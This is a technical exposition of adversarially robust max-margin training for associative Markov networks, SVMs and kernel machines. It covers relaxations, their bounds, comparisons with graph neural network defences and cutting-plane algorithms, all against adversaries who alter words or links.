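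The program can also include any other linear limit, such as a cap on the number of links that change at each page. A limit can also give more weight to links that are harder to change. Wang and Gong weight links this way, because an attacker can link two of its own nodes more easily than two that belong to other people.

### The relaxation and its dual

The next steps follow CACC. Zhou and Vorobeychik replace each triple product with a variable z_il^k that may exceed none of its three factors:

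$$0\le z_{il}^k\le y_i^k,\qquad z_{il}^k\le y_l^k,\qquad z_{il}^k\le e_{il}$$

They rely on non-negative link weights, as before, to make z equal the product of whole-number factors, and then allow fractional values and take the dual. With a price μ for each deletion, and with multipliers γ and σ that split each link's reward between its two pages and the link itself, the training problem is

$$\min_{w,\,\xi,\,\mu,\,\eta,\,\gamma,\,\sigma,\,r}\;\tfrac12\|w\|^2+C\,\xi$$

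$$\text{subject to}\quad \xi\;\ge\;\mu D^-+\sum_i\eta_i+\sum_{(i,l)\in E} r_{il}-\sum_{i,j,k} w_j^k x_{ij}\hat y_i^k$$

$$\eta_i\;\ge\;1-\hat y_i^k+\sum_j w_j^k x_{ij}+\sum_{l:\,(i,l)\in E}\gamma_{il}^k,\qquad \sigma_{il}^k+\gamma_{il}^k+\gamma_{li}^k\;\ge\;w_e^k$$

$$r_{il}\;\ge\;\sum_k\big(\sigma_{il}^k-w_e^k\,\hat y_i^k\hat y_l^k\big),\qquad r_{il}\ge-\mu,\qquad w_e,\,\mu,\,\gamma,\,\sigma\ge 0$$

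Here r_il is the better of two options for the attacker, keeping the link or paying μ to delete it. The program is a convex quadratic program, and its ξ is an upper bound on the robust loss. (The version in the paper's appendix subtracts D⁻ times the price, so a larger budget would lower the loss. The derivation gives the plus sign above.)

### How far the bound can be from the truth

For attributes, the relaxation is exact with two labels if the adversary pays a price for each change. Zhou and Vorobeychik's relaxation lacks this property, as a network of two pages shows. Both have true label 1, neither has attributes, and their link adds 4 to the score if they agree on either label. The adversary may delete the link for free. Whether it does so or not, labelling both pages wrongly gives a loss of 2, and no other choice does better. If every variable is ½, the objective is

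$$4\left(\tfrac12+\tfrac12\right)-4\cdot\tfrac12+1=3$$

The half-deleted link's reward is counted twice, once for each label, while the true labelling loses half of its own reward. With a link weight of a ≥ 2, the relaxed loss is 1 + a/2, while the true loss stays at 2. Training on the relaxation therefore favours smaller link weights, an incentive that no real attack creates.

Zhou and Vorobeychik limit the total error with a rounding argument that extends the one Taskar and colleagues used for ordinary AMNs. Each round now also draws a choice of "keep" or "delete" and applies it to every undecided link whose fractional value for that choice reaches the threshold. As with the labels, the probability of each choice equals its fractional value. With K labels, the probability that a link is kept and both its pages are labelled k is at least z_il^k/(K + 4). With two labels, the rounded attack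 therefore keeps, on average, at least a sixth of the relaxation's link reward.

Let w\* be the weights that minimise the exact robust objective F, and w° the weights that minimise the relaxed objective F̂. The theorem states that

$$\hat F(w^\circ)-F(w^*)\;\le\;\frac{K+3}{K+4}\,C\,|E|\,\varepsilon$$

where ε is the largest link weight in w\*. The bound grows with the penalty C on errors, the number of links and the strength of the links, but it doesn't depend on the deletion budget. If the attacker can also add links, |E| becomes |E| + K·D⁺. Since F̂ is never below F, the true objective at w° exceeds the best possible value by no more than this amount.

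The proof has a gap because rounding keeps the attack within budget only on average, so a rounded attack may delete more than D⁻ links. The proof then replaces those deletions with the best D⁻ deletions for the same labels, on the assumption that this can't reduce the damage. That assumption is false if the rounded attack was over budget.

A simpler argument gives almost the same bound. Suppose the adversary picks the labelling with the highest sum of attribute evidence and Hamming distance, then deletes the D⁻ links that contribute most to the true labelling's score. This attack is within budget, and its value falls short of the relaxed optimum by at most the relaxation's link reward, which is at most |E|ε. The bound is then C|E|ε, so for two labels the gap in the proof only removes the factor of 5/6.

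Both bounds are weak in practice. With all weights at zero, the objective is C times the number of objects, so the difference can never be larger than that. On a graph the size of the Reuters one, with 862 objects and 1,860 links, the theorem gives no tighter limit once ε exceeds about 0.56. A user also can't calculate ε from the trained model, because ε is a property of the exact solution.

### A tighter relaxation

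The constraint that stops double counting for attributes has a counterpart for links:

$$\sum_k z_{il}^k\;\le\;e_{il}$$

Every real attack satisfies this constraint, because two pages can agree on only one label. In the two-page network, the constraint limits the link reward in the relaxation to at most 4e. The true labelling's reward cancels this, so the optimum falls to the correct value of 2. The dual also becomes smaller, as it does with attributes.

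The relaxation is exact under this constraint when there are two labels and each change carries a penalty μ. The published papers do not include the following argument. Once the labels are fixed, the attacker can decide about each link separately. Keeping a link contributes its reward under the chosen labels minus its reward under the true ones, and deleting it contributes −μ. The attacker takes the larger value. A link's reward is never lower when its pages have the same label than when their labels differ, and taking the larger of two values preserves that order. The attacked network therefore still meets Kolmogorov and Zabih's condition, and a minimum cut finds the worst attack. The same reasoning covers added links. In the linear program, choosing the best e_il for given values of z leaves an ordinary AMN program with changed link weights, and this program has an integral optimum for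 two labels.

Suppose both labels have link weight w, and the adversary incurs a penalty μ for each link it deletes or adds. If w exceeds μ, deletion reduces the weight of each link within a class to μ, and addition creates a link of weight w − μ between every unlinked pair of objects from different classes.

Torkamani's expectation was thus too pessimistic for an adversary who is penalized for each change. A hard budget still causes the kind of error described for attributes. In the toy network, the true loss is 2 with zero or one deletion and 4 with two, so the tighter relaxation gives 3 instead of 2 for a budget of one.

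### Tests on four graphs

Zhou and Vorobeychik tested R-AMN, their robust AMN, on four datasets, each reduced to two classes. In three of them, they varied how many words the model could use, to see whether links matter more when the text is less informative. In the fourth, Reuters, they always used 200 words but varied how they chose them.

| Dataset | Objects | Links | Source of the links | Words in the weaker and stronger versions |
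| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reuters | 862 | 1,860 | Three most similar articles | 200 at random from the 600 most frequent; 200 most frequent |
| WebKB | 877 | 2,282 | Three most similar web pages | 200; 300 |
| Cora | 852 | 838 | Citations | 600; 1,433 |
| CiteSeer | 1,192 | 953 | Citations | 500; 1,000 |

Half of each dataset was used for training and half for testing, and results were averaged over 20 splits. C and the training budget were chosen by cross-validation against a simulated attacker who could change 10% of the links, regardless of the attack's strength at test time. The test attacks were the two optimised ones, one that only deletes links and one that also adds them, and random versions that delete links within classes and add links between classes.

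The paper reports the accuracies only in plots, but the pattern is consistent. After the attacker changed a small share of the links, the ordinary AMN was less accurate than a linear SVM that ignores links. R-AMN lost accuracy much more slowly and remained more accurate than the SVM in every setting, even when the attacker changed a relatively large share of the links. The attacks reduced accuracy more when the words were less informative.

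The citation graphs are better evidence here than Reuters and WebKB, whose links are computed from text similarity. A defender could recompute those links if an adversary changed them.

### The comparison with graph neural networks

A graph convolutional network (GCN) is a neural network that classifies each node from its own features and those of its neighbours. It usually works in a transductive setting, where the labelled and unlabelled nodes are in one graph and all of them are available during training. An attack on that graph therefore also corrupts the training data. Zhou and Vorobeychik used an attack of this kind that Zügner and Günnemann designed against GCNs in 2019. They attacked a training graph and a test graph separately, then trained R-AMN on the first and tested it on the second.

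R-AMN's accuracy barely changed, while the GCN's fell sharply. Zhou and Vorobeychik also trained a GCN on attacked graphs, using a method by Xu and colleagues, but it did not withstand the attack either. The GCN was also vulnerable to the link attack designed for AMNs, though less so.

This comparison favours R-AMN because the attacker chose its changes to harm a GCN. Wang and Gong found that Nettack, an earlier attack on GCNs, worked better than their own attack against a GCN but much worse against collective classifiers. R-AMN may therefore seem stable partly because the attack transfers badly to it. In a fair test, the attacker would choose changes to the training graph that harm R-AMN.

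On unattacked data, R-AMN was slightly less accurate than the GCN on WebKB and more accurate on Reuters, where about 10% of the links join articles from different classes. When Zhou and Vorobeychik removed each link between different classes with a probability of 0.5 or 0.8, the GCN improved. Its lead over R-AMN became significant on WebKB, while the difference stayed fairly small on the other datasets. Robustness therefore reduces accuracy on unattacked data most when very few links join different classes.

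Later work has surpassed both neural baselines. Gosch, Geisler and colleagues (2023) found in *Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks* that most of the robustness reported for Xu and colleagues' method came from self-training, in which a first model labels the test nodes on the clean graph and the final model learns from those labels. Without this leaked information about the test nodes, training on attacked graphs could even make a GCN less robust. A more flexible network, which learns how far to spread information along the links, did much better on nodes it had not seen in training.

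The plain GCN is now mainly a reference point. *GJDNet* (2026) reports higher accuracy than all its baselines on Cora and CiteSeer with up to 25% of the links changed. On PubMed, another citation graph, the older defence SimPGCN was more accurate once the attacker changed 10% or more of the links. *Pruning Graphs by Adversarial Robustness Evaluation to Strengthen GNN Defenses* (2025) scores how well each link resists perturbation and removes the weak ones.

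Such gains call for caution, because many defences look strong only against attackers who do not adapt to them. *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* (2023) attacked seven defences with methods adapted to each. All were less robust than their papers had claimed, and an undefended GCN beat some of them. *GPromptShield* (2026) explains that most defences rely on some property to tell malicious links from genuine ones, and an attacker who knows the property can choose links that preserve it. Newer work has begun to test against such attackers. *RGDM* (2026), for example, still reports an improvement against an attacker who knows the defence and changes the graph after the defence has processed it.

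The budgets in these tests can also be unrealistic. Gosch and colleagues point out that changing 5% of the links in one citation graph means 798 changes, when the average paper has fewer than six links. With only a global limit, an attacker can replace all the links of many papers. *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (2026) adds that a real adversary may not be able to change arbitrary links. A spammer can link to a newspaper but can't easily make the newspaper link back. If R-AMN distinguished the direction of links, it could represent this by fixing the links that the spammer doesn't control.

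## When does robust training amount to a penalty on the weights?

CACC and R-AMN use separate variables to represent the adversary, at least one for every word or link it could change. For some perturbation sets, the worst-case loss equals the ordinary loss plus a norm of the weights, so these variables are unnecessary and robust training only adds one more penalty to ordinary training.

### The result for binary classifiers

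Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2009), in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, proved this for classifiers that label each example separately. Take n examples x_i with labels t_i of +1 or −1. The adversary may move each example by some δ_i, as long as the sizes of all the moves add up to at most B. If no linear classifier labels every example correctly, then for every w

$$\max_{\sum_i\|\delta_i\|\le B}\;\sum_i\max\big[0,\,1-t_i\,w\cdot(x_i+\delta_i)\big]\;=\;\sum_i\max\big[0,\,1-t_i\,w\cdot x_i\big]+B\,\|w\|_*$$

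Here ‖w‖\* is the dual norm, the largest value of w·δ over all δ of norm at most 1. It measures how far a change of size 1 can move the score. If the size of a change is its Euclidean length, the dual norm is the Euclidean length of w. If the size is the sum of the absolute values of the change's entries, the dual norm is the largest absolute weight. If the size is the largest of those absolute values, the dual norm is the sum of the absolute weights.

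The proof first bounds how much the adversary can raise the loss. A move of size s lowers an example's margin t w·x by at most s‖w‖\*, and the hinge loss rises no faster than the margin falls. With a total budget of B, the adversary can therefore raise the total loss by at most B‖w‖\*. To reach this bound, it needs an example whose hinge loss is already positive. Every w leaves at least one such example, because no classifier gets everything right. Using the whole budget on that example raises the loss by exactly B‖w‖\*.

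For separable data, the right side is only an upper bound. Suppose the data have a single feature and two examples, one at 2 (label +1) and one at −2 (label −1), and B is 1. At w = 1 both margins are 2, and moving an example by 1 still leaves it a margin of at least 1. The worst-case loss is therefore 0, but the formula gives 1.

The theorem covers a family of perturbation sets. Xu and colleagues start from a set of moves that is bounded, symmetric and contains zero. The adversary must at least be able to make any of these moves on any one example. At most, it may move all the examples at once, scaling each move by that example's share, where the shares sum to 1. An example with a share of 0.3 then moves by 0.3 times some move in the set. These two extremes and everything between them give the same penalty. For example, the penalty is the same whether the adversary can move only one example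 by up to B or can divide B among a thousand examples.

### When each example has its own limit

Suppose instead that the adversary may move every example by up to B. The worst-case loss is now

$$\sum_i\max\big[0,\;1-t_i\,w\cdot x_i+B\,\|w\|_*\big]$$

The norm is inside the hinge, so the amount it adds to the loss depends on each example's margin. An example with a margin of 1 or less adds the full B‖w‖\*, but one with a margin of at least 1 + B‖w‖\* adds nothing, because the adversary can't push its margin below 1. The strength of the penalty therefore depends on how many examples have margins below 1 + B‖w‖\*, which changes as the weights change.

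Moving the norm outside the hinge gives the upper bound nB‖w‖\*, which is n times the penalty for a shared limit. Xu and colleagues consider separate limits overly conservative because such limits let the adversary disturb every example in the worst direction at once. The objection is fair if the disturbance is random noise. In spam filtering, though, each sender edits its own email without using up anyone else's budget, so separate limits, which both Globerson and Roweis (in their joint work) and Teo and colleagues used, seem more realistic.

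In regression no example escapes the penalty. Ribeiro, Vävinggren and colleagues (2025), in *Kernel Learning with Adversarial Features*, study an adversary who may change each example's feature vector by up to B in Euclidean length. For a target value y_i and a prediction f(x_i), the worst squared error is

$$\big(|y_i-f(x_i)|+B\,\|f\|\big)^2=(y_i-f(x_i))^2+2B\,|y_i-f(x_i)|\,\|f\|+B^2\|f\|^2$$

where ‖f‖ is the length of the weight vector. The last term is the penalty of ordinary ridge regression. The middle term grows with the errors, so noisier data automatically get a stronger penalty. Ribeiro and colleagues prove that a user can therefore choose B without knowing the noise level, which is not true of the penalty in ridge regression. In their tests, a default value of B often did about as well as ridge regression with a penalty chosen by cross-validation.

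### What an ordinary SVM already protects against

An SVM normally has the penalty ½‖w‖² instead of a multiple of ‖w‖, but this only changes the constant. Suppose ordinary training with the constant C gives non-zero weights w̄. At w̄, the penalty ½‖w‖² has the same slope as ‖w̄‖·‖w‖, so w̄ also minimises the total hinge loss plus (‖w̄‖/C)‖w‖. For data that no linear classifier separates, this is the robust problem with B = ‖w̄‖/C. For example, if w̄ has length 2 and C is 10, the weights from ordinary training are also optimal for robust training against moves that total 0.2.

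This also gives a way to choose the penalty. If the user knows the noise distribution, they can simulate it to find the total B that the noise exceeds only 5% of the time. With 95% probability, the penalized objective is then an upper bound on the hinge loss on the noisy data.

Xu and colleagues use the same idea to explain why SVMs do well on new data. They treat the test set as a disturbed copy of the training set and pair test examples with training examples that have the same label and lie within a distance B. The average test error over the pairs is at most the average training hinge loss plus B‖w‖. For any fixed B, the share of unpaired examples goes to zero as the number of independent examples grows. This argument is of little use in collective classification, where the training data may be a single large network with nothing to pair it with.

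### The change in the feature difference

With structured outputs, one change to the input affects the score of every output, and by different amounts. Torkamani and Lowd (2014), in *On Robustness and Regularization of Structural Support Vector Machines*, extended the result to this case. The hinge loss depends on the input only through the feature difference φ(x,y) − φ(x,ŷ). Let δ be the amount by which the adversary changes it:

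$$\varphi(\tilde x,y)-\varphi(\tilde x,\hat y)=\varphi(x,y)-\varphi(x,\hat y)+\delta_y(\tilde x)$$

This only defines δ, so it involves no approximation. In an AMN, the feature for word j and label k counts the pages that contain the word and have the label. The corresponding entry of δ is

$$\delta_j^k=\sum_i(\tilde x_{ij}-x_{ij})(y_i^k-\hat y_i^k)$$

The second factor is zero on every page y labels correctly, so a switched word matters only on pages y gets wrong.

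The next step is where the approximation enters. Torkamani and Lowd collect every δ that the adversary could cause, for any allowed input and any output, in one set 𝒟. They then let the adversary pick any δ from 𝒟, whichever output y it is combined with. This gives the adversary more options, so

$$\ell_{\mathcal S}(w)\;\le\;\max_{y\in\mathcal Y}\big[w\cdot\varphi(x,y)-w\cdot\varphi(x,\hat y)+\Delta(y,\hat y)\big]+\max_{\delta\in\mathcal D}\,w\cdot\delta$$

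The two maximisations separate because δ no longer depends on y. The first is the ordinary structured hinge loss and the second is the penalty. The inequality still holds if we replace 𝒟 with a larger set that has a simpler shape.

Unlike the theorem for binary classifiers, this theorem doesn't require the data to be non-separable, because the adversary gains w·δ even when y is the true output. No real attack can do that, since subtracting the true output's features from themselves gives zero on every input.

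### Ellipsoids

Suppose 𝒟 is the set of all δ with ‖Mδ‖ ≤ 1, where M is a symmetric positive definite matrix. With the Euclidean norm this is an ellipsoid, and Torkamani and Lowd use the word for other norms too. To find the penalty, substitute ν = Mδ, so that δ = M⁻¹ν:

$$\max_{\|M\delta\|\le1}w\cdot\delta=\max_{\|\nu\|\le1}w\cdot M^{-1}\nu=\max_{\|\nu\|\le1}(M^{-1}w)\cdot\nu=\|M^{-1}w\|_*$$

The third expression uses the symmetry of M, and the last is the definition of the dual norm. The training problem becomes

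$$\min_{w,\;\xi}\;\tfrac12\|w\|^2+C\big(\xi+\|M^{-1}w\|_*\big)$$

$$\text{subject to}\quad \xi\;\ge\;w\cdot\varphi(x,y)-w\cdot\varphi(x,\hat y)+\Delta(y,\hat y)\quad\text{for all } y\in\mathcal Y$$

The constraints are the same as in an ordinary structural SVM, so the solver can use the same algorithm for loss-augmented inference and never has to search over inputs.

If M is diagonal, a large entry means that the adversary can hardly change the corresponding feature, so the penalty on its weight is small. If M is the identity divided by B, the penalty is B‖w‖\*. Xu and colleagues point out that people often make such assumptions without noticing. For example, scaling all features to the same variance before training amounts to assuming that features with a wide spread also suffer larger disturbances.

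### Polyhedra and combinations

An ellipsoid centred at zero is symmetric, but an adversary may find it easier to raise a feature than to lower it. A polyhedron {δ : Aδ ≤ b} can represent this. Since the adversary may leave the input alone, δ = 0 satisfies the constraints and b has no negative entries. Linear programming duality gives

$$\max_{A\delta\le b}w\cdot\delta=\min_{\lambda\ge0}\;b\cdot\lambda\quad\text{subject to}\quad A^{\mathsf T}\lambda=w$$

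The learner can substitute w = Aᵀλ everywhere and train λ instead of w, with b·λ as the penalty. For example, if the adversary can lower a single feature's difference by at most 1 or raise it by at most 3, the constraints are δ ≤ 3 and −δ ≤ 1, so w = λ₁ − λ₂ and the penalty is 3λ₁ + λ₂. This penalty is 3 per unit of positive weight and 1 per unit of negative weight. An ellipsoid would have to allow changes of 3 in both directions, so the penalty would be 3 per unit for either sign.

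If no λ ≥ 0 satisfies Aᵀλ = w, the polyhedron is unbounded in a direction that raises the score, so the adversary's gain is infinite. The substitution rules out such weights.

When both kinds of limit apply, the penalty is

$$\min_{\lambda\ge0}\;\|M^{-1}(w-A^{\mathsf T}\lambda)\|_*+b\cdot\lambda$$

The weights are split into a part Aᵀλ, which the linear limits account for, and a remainder, which the ellipsoid accounts for. Minimising over λ gives the split with the smallest total penalty. Setting λ to zero gives the penalty for the ellipsoid alone, so adding a limit on the adversary never increases the penalty.

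For example, suppose three features have weights 3, 2 and 1, and the absolute changes may total at most 2. The adversary changes only the first feature, for a penalty of 2 · 3 = 6. Now suppose also that no feature may rise by more than 1. Setting λ = 1 for the first feature adds 1 to the penalty and reduces that feature's weight to 2. The largest weight is then 2, which adds 2 · 2 = 4. The total is 5, the sum of the two largest original weights, which is also what Globerson and Roweis's program gave for two deletions.

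### From a budget on the input to a penalty

A user is more likely to know how many words a spammer can change than how far a feature difference can move. Torkamani gives a conversion for features that are sums of products, such as the number of linked pairs of pages that are both spam. Because all inputs must lie between 0 and 1, a product changes by at most the sum of the absolute changes in its factors. The outputs multiply this change by −1, 0 or 1, which cannot make it larger. So if the absolute changes to the inputs total at most B, and no input appears in more than d features, the absolute entries of δ total at most dB. The penalty is then dB times the largest absolute weight.

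A limit on the sum of changes leads to a penalty on the largest weight, because an adversary with a fixed total does the most damage by applying all of it to the feature with that weight. Once one weight reaches a given size, raising the others to that size doesn't increase the penalty, so training tends to produce many weights at the same maximum. Torkamani had seen this pattern in the weights that CACC learned against such an adversary, which led him to look for an equivalent penalty.

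Other norms can give a penalty that grows with the number of pages, which doesn't happen with a limit on the sum. If the Euclidean length of the change is at most B, an adversary can change a word's value slightly on all N pages, and these changes all add to the same feature because the pages share their weights. For word features and two labels, Torkamani's conversion gives a penalty of B√(2N) times the Euclidean length of w. With 10,000 pages, √(2N) is about 141.

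The conversion treats links in the same way as words. For a network of political blogs, Torkamani and Lowd set one budget B_w for words and another, B_e, for links. They fitted both budgets and both labels into a single set:

$$\sum_{j,k}\frac{|\delta_j^k|}{4B_w}+\sum_k\frac{|\delta_e^k|}{4B_e}\;\le\;1$$

The penalty is four times whichever is larger, B_w times the largest word weight or B_e times the largest link weight. R-AMN needed triple products and a new dual to handle link changes, but here link changes require only one more term.

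A direct count gives a smaller penalty. With non-negative weights, switching a word on one page changes the bracket in the hinge loss by at most the gap between the word's weights for two labels, and changing a link changes it by at most the largest link weight. The robust loss is therefore at most

$$\ell(w;x,\hat y)+B_w\,G+B_e\max_k w_e^k$$

where G is the largest such gap for any word. The two added terms come to at most half of Torkamani and Lowd's penalty. The constant matters little when the learner tunes the strength of the penalty on validation data, as they did. It does matter to someone who wants a guarantee for a finished model.

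### What is exact and what is only a bound

The equivalence is exact for an adversary who chooses δ directly from the set 𝒟. A real adversary chooses an input, which determines a different δ for each output. 𝒟 leaves out this connection, so the bound can combine the output that has the highest ordinary loss with a change that would have raised the loss only for some other output.

For example, the two-page network from earlier, with weights (1, 1) and one deletion allowed, has a true robust loss of 0, because a deletion only raises wrong labellings from −1 to 0 and adds nothing to the true labelling. The bound is 1, because it adds the 1 for a wrong labelling to the 0 for the true one. This is the value for the tightest possible 𝒟, which contains only changes that a real deletion causes.

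The table compares this bound with the true loss and the linear relaxation, using the tighter relaxation for links. The toy network is the one with "casino" on page A.

| Network and attack | True robust loss | Linear relaxation | Penalty with the tightest set |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two pages, one word deleted | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Two pages, two words deleted | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Toy network, one word changed | 5 | 5 | 5 |
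| Toy network, two words changed | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Toy network, one link deleted | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Toy network, two links deleted | 4 | 4 | 6 |

The penalty is exact for word changes in the toy network because one labelling, with all three pages legitimate, both has the highest ordinary loss and gains the most from the changes. Deleting a link helps only labellings that give the two linked pages different labels. The all-legitimate labelling therefore gains nothing from deleted links, so the bound for links is too high.

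A simpler shape loses more accuracy. With the tightest set, the second change can gain only 1, by adding "contact" to page A, because no other page contains "casino". The formula with G adds 3 for every change, regardless of what each page contains, so it gives 8 instead of 6 for two changes.

If there are two labels and each attribute has weight for only one of them, the relaxation is at least as tight as the formula with G. As a function of the budget, the formula is a straight line that never falls below the true loss. The relaxed loss is the lowest concave curve with that property, so it can't rise above the line.

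A looser bound can produce the same weights as a tighter one. In the two-page network, the penalty for one deletion equals the attribute's weight a. If C is at least 4, training with this penalty gives the weights (0, 2), so the prediction depends only on the link. The linear relaxation also gave (0, 2), while exact training gave (1, 1).

### Kernel models and the gap between features and inputs

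Work on kernel machines has examined the same gap more closely. A kernel machine is linear in features φ(x), but it computes only their inner products, using a kernel k(x, x′). Xu and colleagues' theorem still applies if the adversary moves φ(x) directly. But some popular kernels, including the Gaussian, always separate the training data in feature space, and the penalty is then only an upper bound.

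Relating such moves to real changes in x takes a second step. For the Gaussian kernel with width parameter γ, changing the input by a Euclidean distance r moves its feature vector by

$$\|\varphi(x')-\varphi(x)\|=\sqrt{2-2e^{-\gamma r^2}}$$

With γ = 1, an input change of 0.1 moves the features by about 0.14. Protection against every feature change of that size therefore includes protection against every input change of up to 0.1. (A table in Ribeiro and colleagues' paper converts a feature radius δ to an input radius with δ where this formula gives δ². For radii below 1, the table therefore promises too much.)

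The reverse does not hold, because most points near φ(x) are not the features of any input. Xu and colleagues claimed in an appendix that for kernels of this type the two adversaries are equally strong. Forghani and Sadoghi Yazdi refuted this with a short counterexample in *Comment on "robustness and regularization of support vector machines" by H. Xu* (2013). Every feature vector of the Gaussian kernel has length 1. If the weight vector is φ(x), the score at x is 1, and no change to the input can raise it, although moving the feature vector directly can. Nothing else in the original paper depends on the claim.

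The kernel also has to be smooth. Xu and colleagues describe one that equals 1 when its two inputs are identical and 0 otherwise. With this kernel, any change to an input, however small, moves its features by √2, so a penalty that protects against small feature changes gives no protection against changes to the input. An SVM with this kernel can fit its training data perfectly and still be wrong on half of all new examples.

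Recent papers handle this trade-off differently. Ribeiro and colleagues accept the looser feature-space adversary because a formula gives its worst case. The training problem is convex in the model whether the adversary changes the inputs or the features, but finding the worst input change is generally intractable. Their solver repeatedly fits an ordinary kernel ridge regression, reweighting the examples each round. It usually converges in a few rounds, each taking on the order of n³ steps for n examples.

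*Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) keeps the adversary in the input space and approximates its worst change using the kernel's derivatives. The approximate training problem is convex for two classes but not for more. This is a poor sign for structured prediction, which resembles classification with an enormous number of classes.

In their experiments, kernel machines trained without adversarial examples were consistently more robust to input changes than neural networks trained in the standard way, by up to 40 percentage points on multiclass problems and 70 on binary ones. On some datasets they were nearly as robust as adversarially trained networks. This fits the view that a norm penalty in feature space gives protection, but the two kinds of model differ in so many other ways that the comparison can't isolate the penalty's effect. Yadav and colleagues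 also cite an earlier study that found SVMs with linear and Gaussian kernels not to be robust, and report that proper tuning matters.

### Choosing between a penalty and an explicit adversary

| | Penalty on the weights | Explicit adversary (CACC, R-AMN) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Models | Any linear structured predictor | Associative Markov networks |
| Possible changes | Any whose effect on the features the user can bound | Words or links, each with its own derivation |
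| Size of the addition | One variable for a penalty on the largest weight | Several variables for each word or link that the adversary can change |
| Use of the particular network | None, if the set is a simple shape | Accounts for the words and links each page has |
| Exactness | Exact only if one output has the highest ordinary loss and gains most from the changes | Exact with two labels and a price per change, if the relaxation rules out double counting |

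For the graph with 100 objects, 30 attributes and 400 links, CACC has 16,764 variables, while an ordinary AMN with a penalty on its largest attribute weight has 1,764. The penalty adds only one variable, however many objects and attributes there are. It also works with models that have no compact linear program, such as parsers, because it leaves loss-augmented inference unchanged.

The penalty's weakness is that, for a given set of weights, it is the same for every network. A page whose neighbours would keep it correctly labelled after an attack adds nothing to the true robust loss, but the penalty still counts the attack. This matters most for models that already withstand many changes, where the true loss is zero but the bound keeps rising with the budget. CACC's relaxation has a similar but smaller fault under a hard budget.

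A learner can also combine CACC with a weight penalty in one program. If the adversary may change up to D words and B_e links, CACC can handle the words explicitly, and a penalty of B_e times the largest link weight, added to its loss, covers the links. The sum is still an upper bound on the robust loss, because each changed link adds at most the largest link weight to the bracket, however the words change. The combined program remains convex and has one more variable than CACC.

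## How is a max-margin model trained when no compact convex program exists?

CACC and R-AMN both need a linear program that describes the adversary's problem and is small enough to dualise. Many models don't have one. If links can reward different labels as well as equal ones, prediction on a general graph is NP-hard, so no polynomial-size linear program can be exact unless P = NP. Parsing has an exact linear program, but it is very large. A 40-word sentence has 10,660 ways to choose a phrase and the point where it splits in two, so with 10,000 grammar rules its program needs over 100 million variables.

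The features can also be an obstacle. CACC's auxiliary variables each stand for the product of an attribute and a label, so they can't represent a feature such as the ratio of links to words on a page. A large dataset can be an obstacle too. Joachims and colleagues note that the running time of general-purpose solvers grows faster than the number of training examples.

In all these cases the robust loss is still convex in the weights, as long as the score is linear in them. The learner can therefore solve the adversary's problem outside the training program, using a separate routine that finds the worst pair of changed input and output for the current weights.

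### Finding the worst pair for a parser

Consider a parser where words affect the score only through their tags, and an adversary who may replace each word with one from a short list. Let e(v,k) be the score for giving word v the tag k. If the true tag at some position is k̂ and the candidate tree uses k, the best replacement there contributes

$$\max_{v}\;\big[e(v,k)-e(v,\hat k)\big]$$

Suppose a word's true tag is noun. The original word scores 3 as a noun and 1 as a verb, and its only replacement scores 2 as either. For a candidate tree that tags it as a verb, keeping the word contributes 1 − 3 = −2 and replacing it contributes 2 − 2 = 0, so the adversary replaces it.

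A program can calculate this value for every position and tag, use the results in place of the ordinary word scores, and run the usual parsing algorithm. If the distance between trees is a sum over their parts, the program includes it in the scores too. The parser then returns the worst tree, and the replacements chosen when calculating that tree's scores give the worst sentence.

With a limit of D replacements, the parser must keep the best subtree for each number of replacements used so far. Joining two subtrees then involves (D+1)(D+2)/2 combinations instead of one, or ten when D = 3. The method needs much more computation if the grammar scores pairs of words, because one replacement then affects several parts of both trees.

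### Cutting planes with an adversary

The robust version of the one-slack structural SVM has a constraint for every combination of changed inputs and outputs:

$$\frac1n\sum_{t=1}^{n} w\cdot\big[\varphi(\tilde x_t,\hat y_t)-\varphi(\tilde x_t,y_t)\big]\;\ge\;\frac1n\sum_{t=1}^{n}\Delta(y_t,\hat y_t)-\xi\quad\text{for all }\tilde x_t\in\mathcal S_t,\;y_t\in\mathcal Y$$

Few of these constraints affect the solution. A cutting-plane algorithm starts with none of them and adds them as needed:

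1. Minimise ½‖w‖² + Cξ under the constraints collected so far.
2. For each training example, find the worst pair (x̃_t, y_t) at the current weights.
3. Combine these pairs into one constraint by averaging their feature differences and distances.
4. If the current solution violates this constraint by at most ε, stop. Otherwise add it and return to step 1.

The separate searches in step 2 require each example to have its own perturbation set. If the examples share a budget, one search has to cover them all.

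In an earlier example, a spam page contained the words "casino" and "poker", and the spammer could delete one of them. Let each word have a single weight for spam, and let C be 2.

| Round | Weights for "casino" and "poker" | Objective | Worst change | Violation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0, 0 | 0 | Delete "casino" | 1 |
| 2 | 0, 1 | ½ | Delete "poker" | 1 |
| 3 | 1, 1 | 1 | Delete either word | 0 |

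In round 1 every allowed input has the same loss, so the search could have returned any of them. The objective in each round is a lower bound on the optimum, because the solver uses only some of the constraints. When the algorithm stops, increasing ξ by ε satisfies all of them, so the final weights give an objective value within Cε of the optimum.

### How many rounds it takes

Let R be the greatest length of a feature difference φ(x,y) − φ(x,ŷ), and Δ̄ the greatest distance between an output and the truth. For ordinary structural SVMs and any ε up to 4R²C, Joachims and colleagues prove that the number of rounds is at most

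$$\Big\lceil\log_2\frac{\bar\Delta}{4R^2C}\Big\rceil+\Big\lceil\frac{16R^2C}{\varepsilon}\Big\rceil$$

where a negative logarithm counts as zero. The number of training examples does not appear, so the total number of searches grows only in proportion to it.

The proof tracks the lower bound across rounds. Adding a constraint that the current solution violates by γ raises the bound by at least the smaller of Cγ/2 and γ²/(8R²). The bound cannot exceed CΔ̄, the most the objective can be when all weights are zero, so the rounds must end.

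None of these steps depends on the number or source of the constraints. The proof needs a limit on the length of the feature differences, a limit on the distances, and one constraint that holds trivially at ξ = 0. The adversary's version has such a constraint too, because choosing the true output makes both sides zero on any input. The bound therefore also holds for the adversary's version, as long as R also covers the changed inputs. Teo and colleagues reach the same conclusion by treating the changed input and the output together as one "label". They also claim that the number of rounds grows with 1/ε, but omit the details.

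The adversary makes R larger. In an AMN, switching a word on a wrongly labelled page changes two entries of the feature difference by 1 each, so D switches lengthen the difference by at most D√2. Requiring non-negative weights adds constraints to the quadratic program but doesn't weaken the bound, because it can't increase the curvature of the dual objective.

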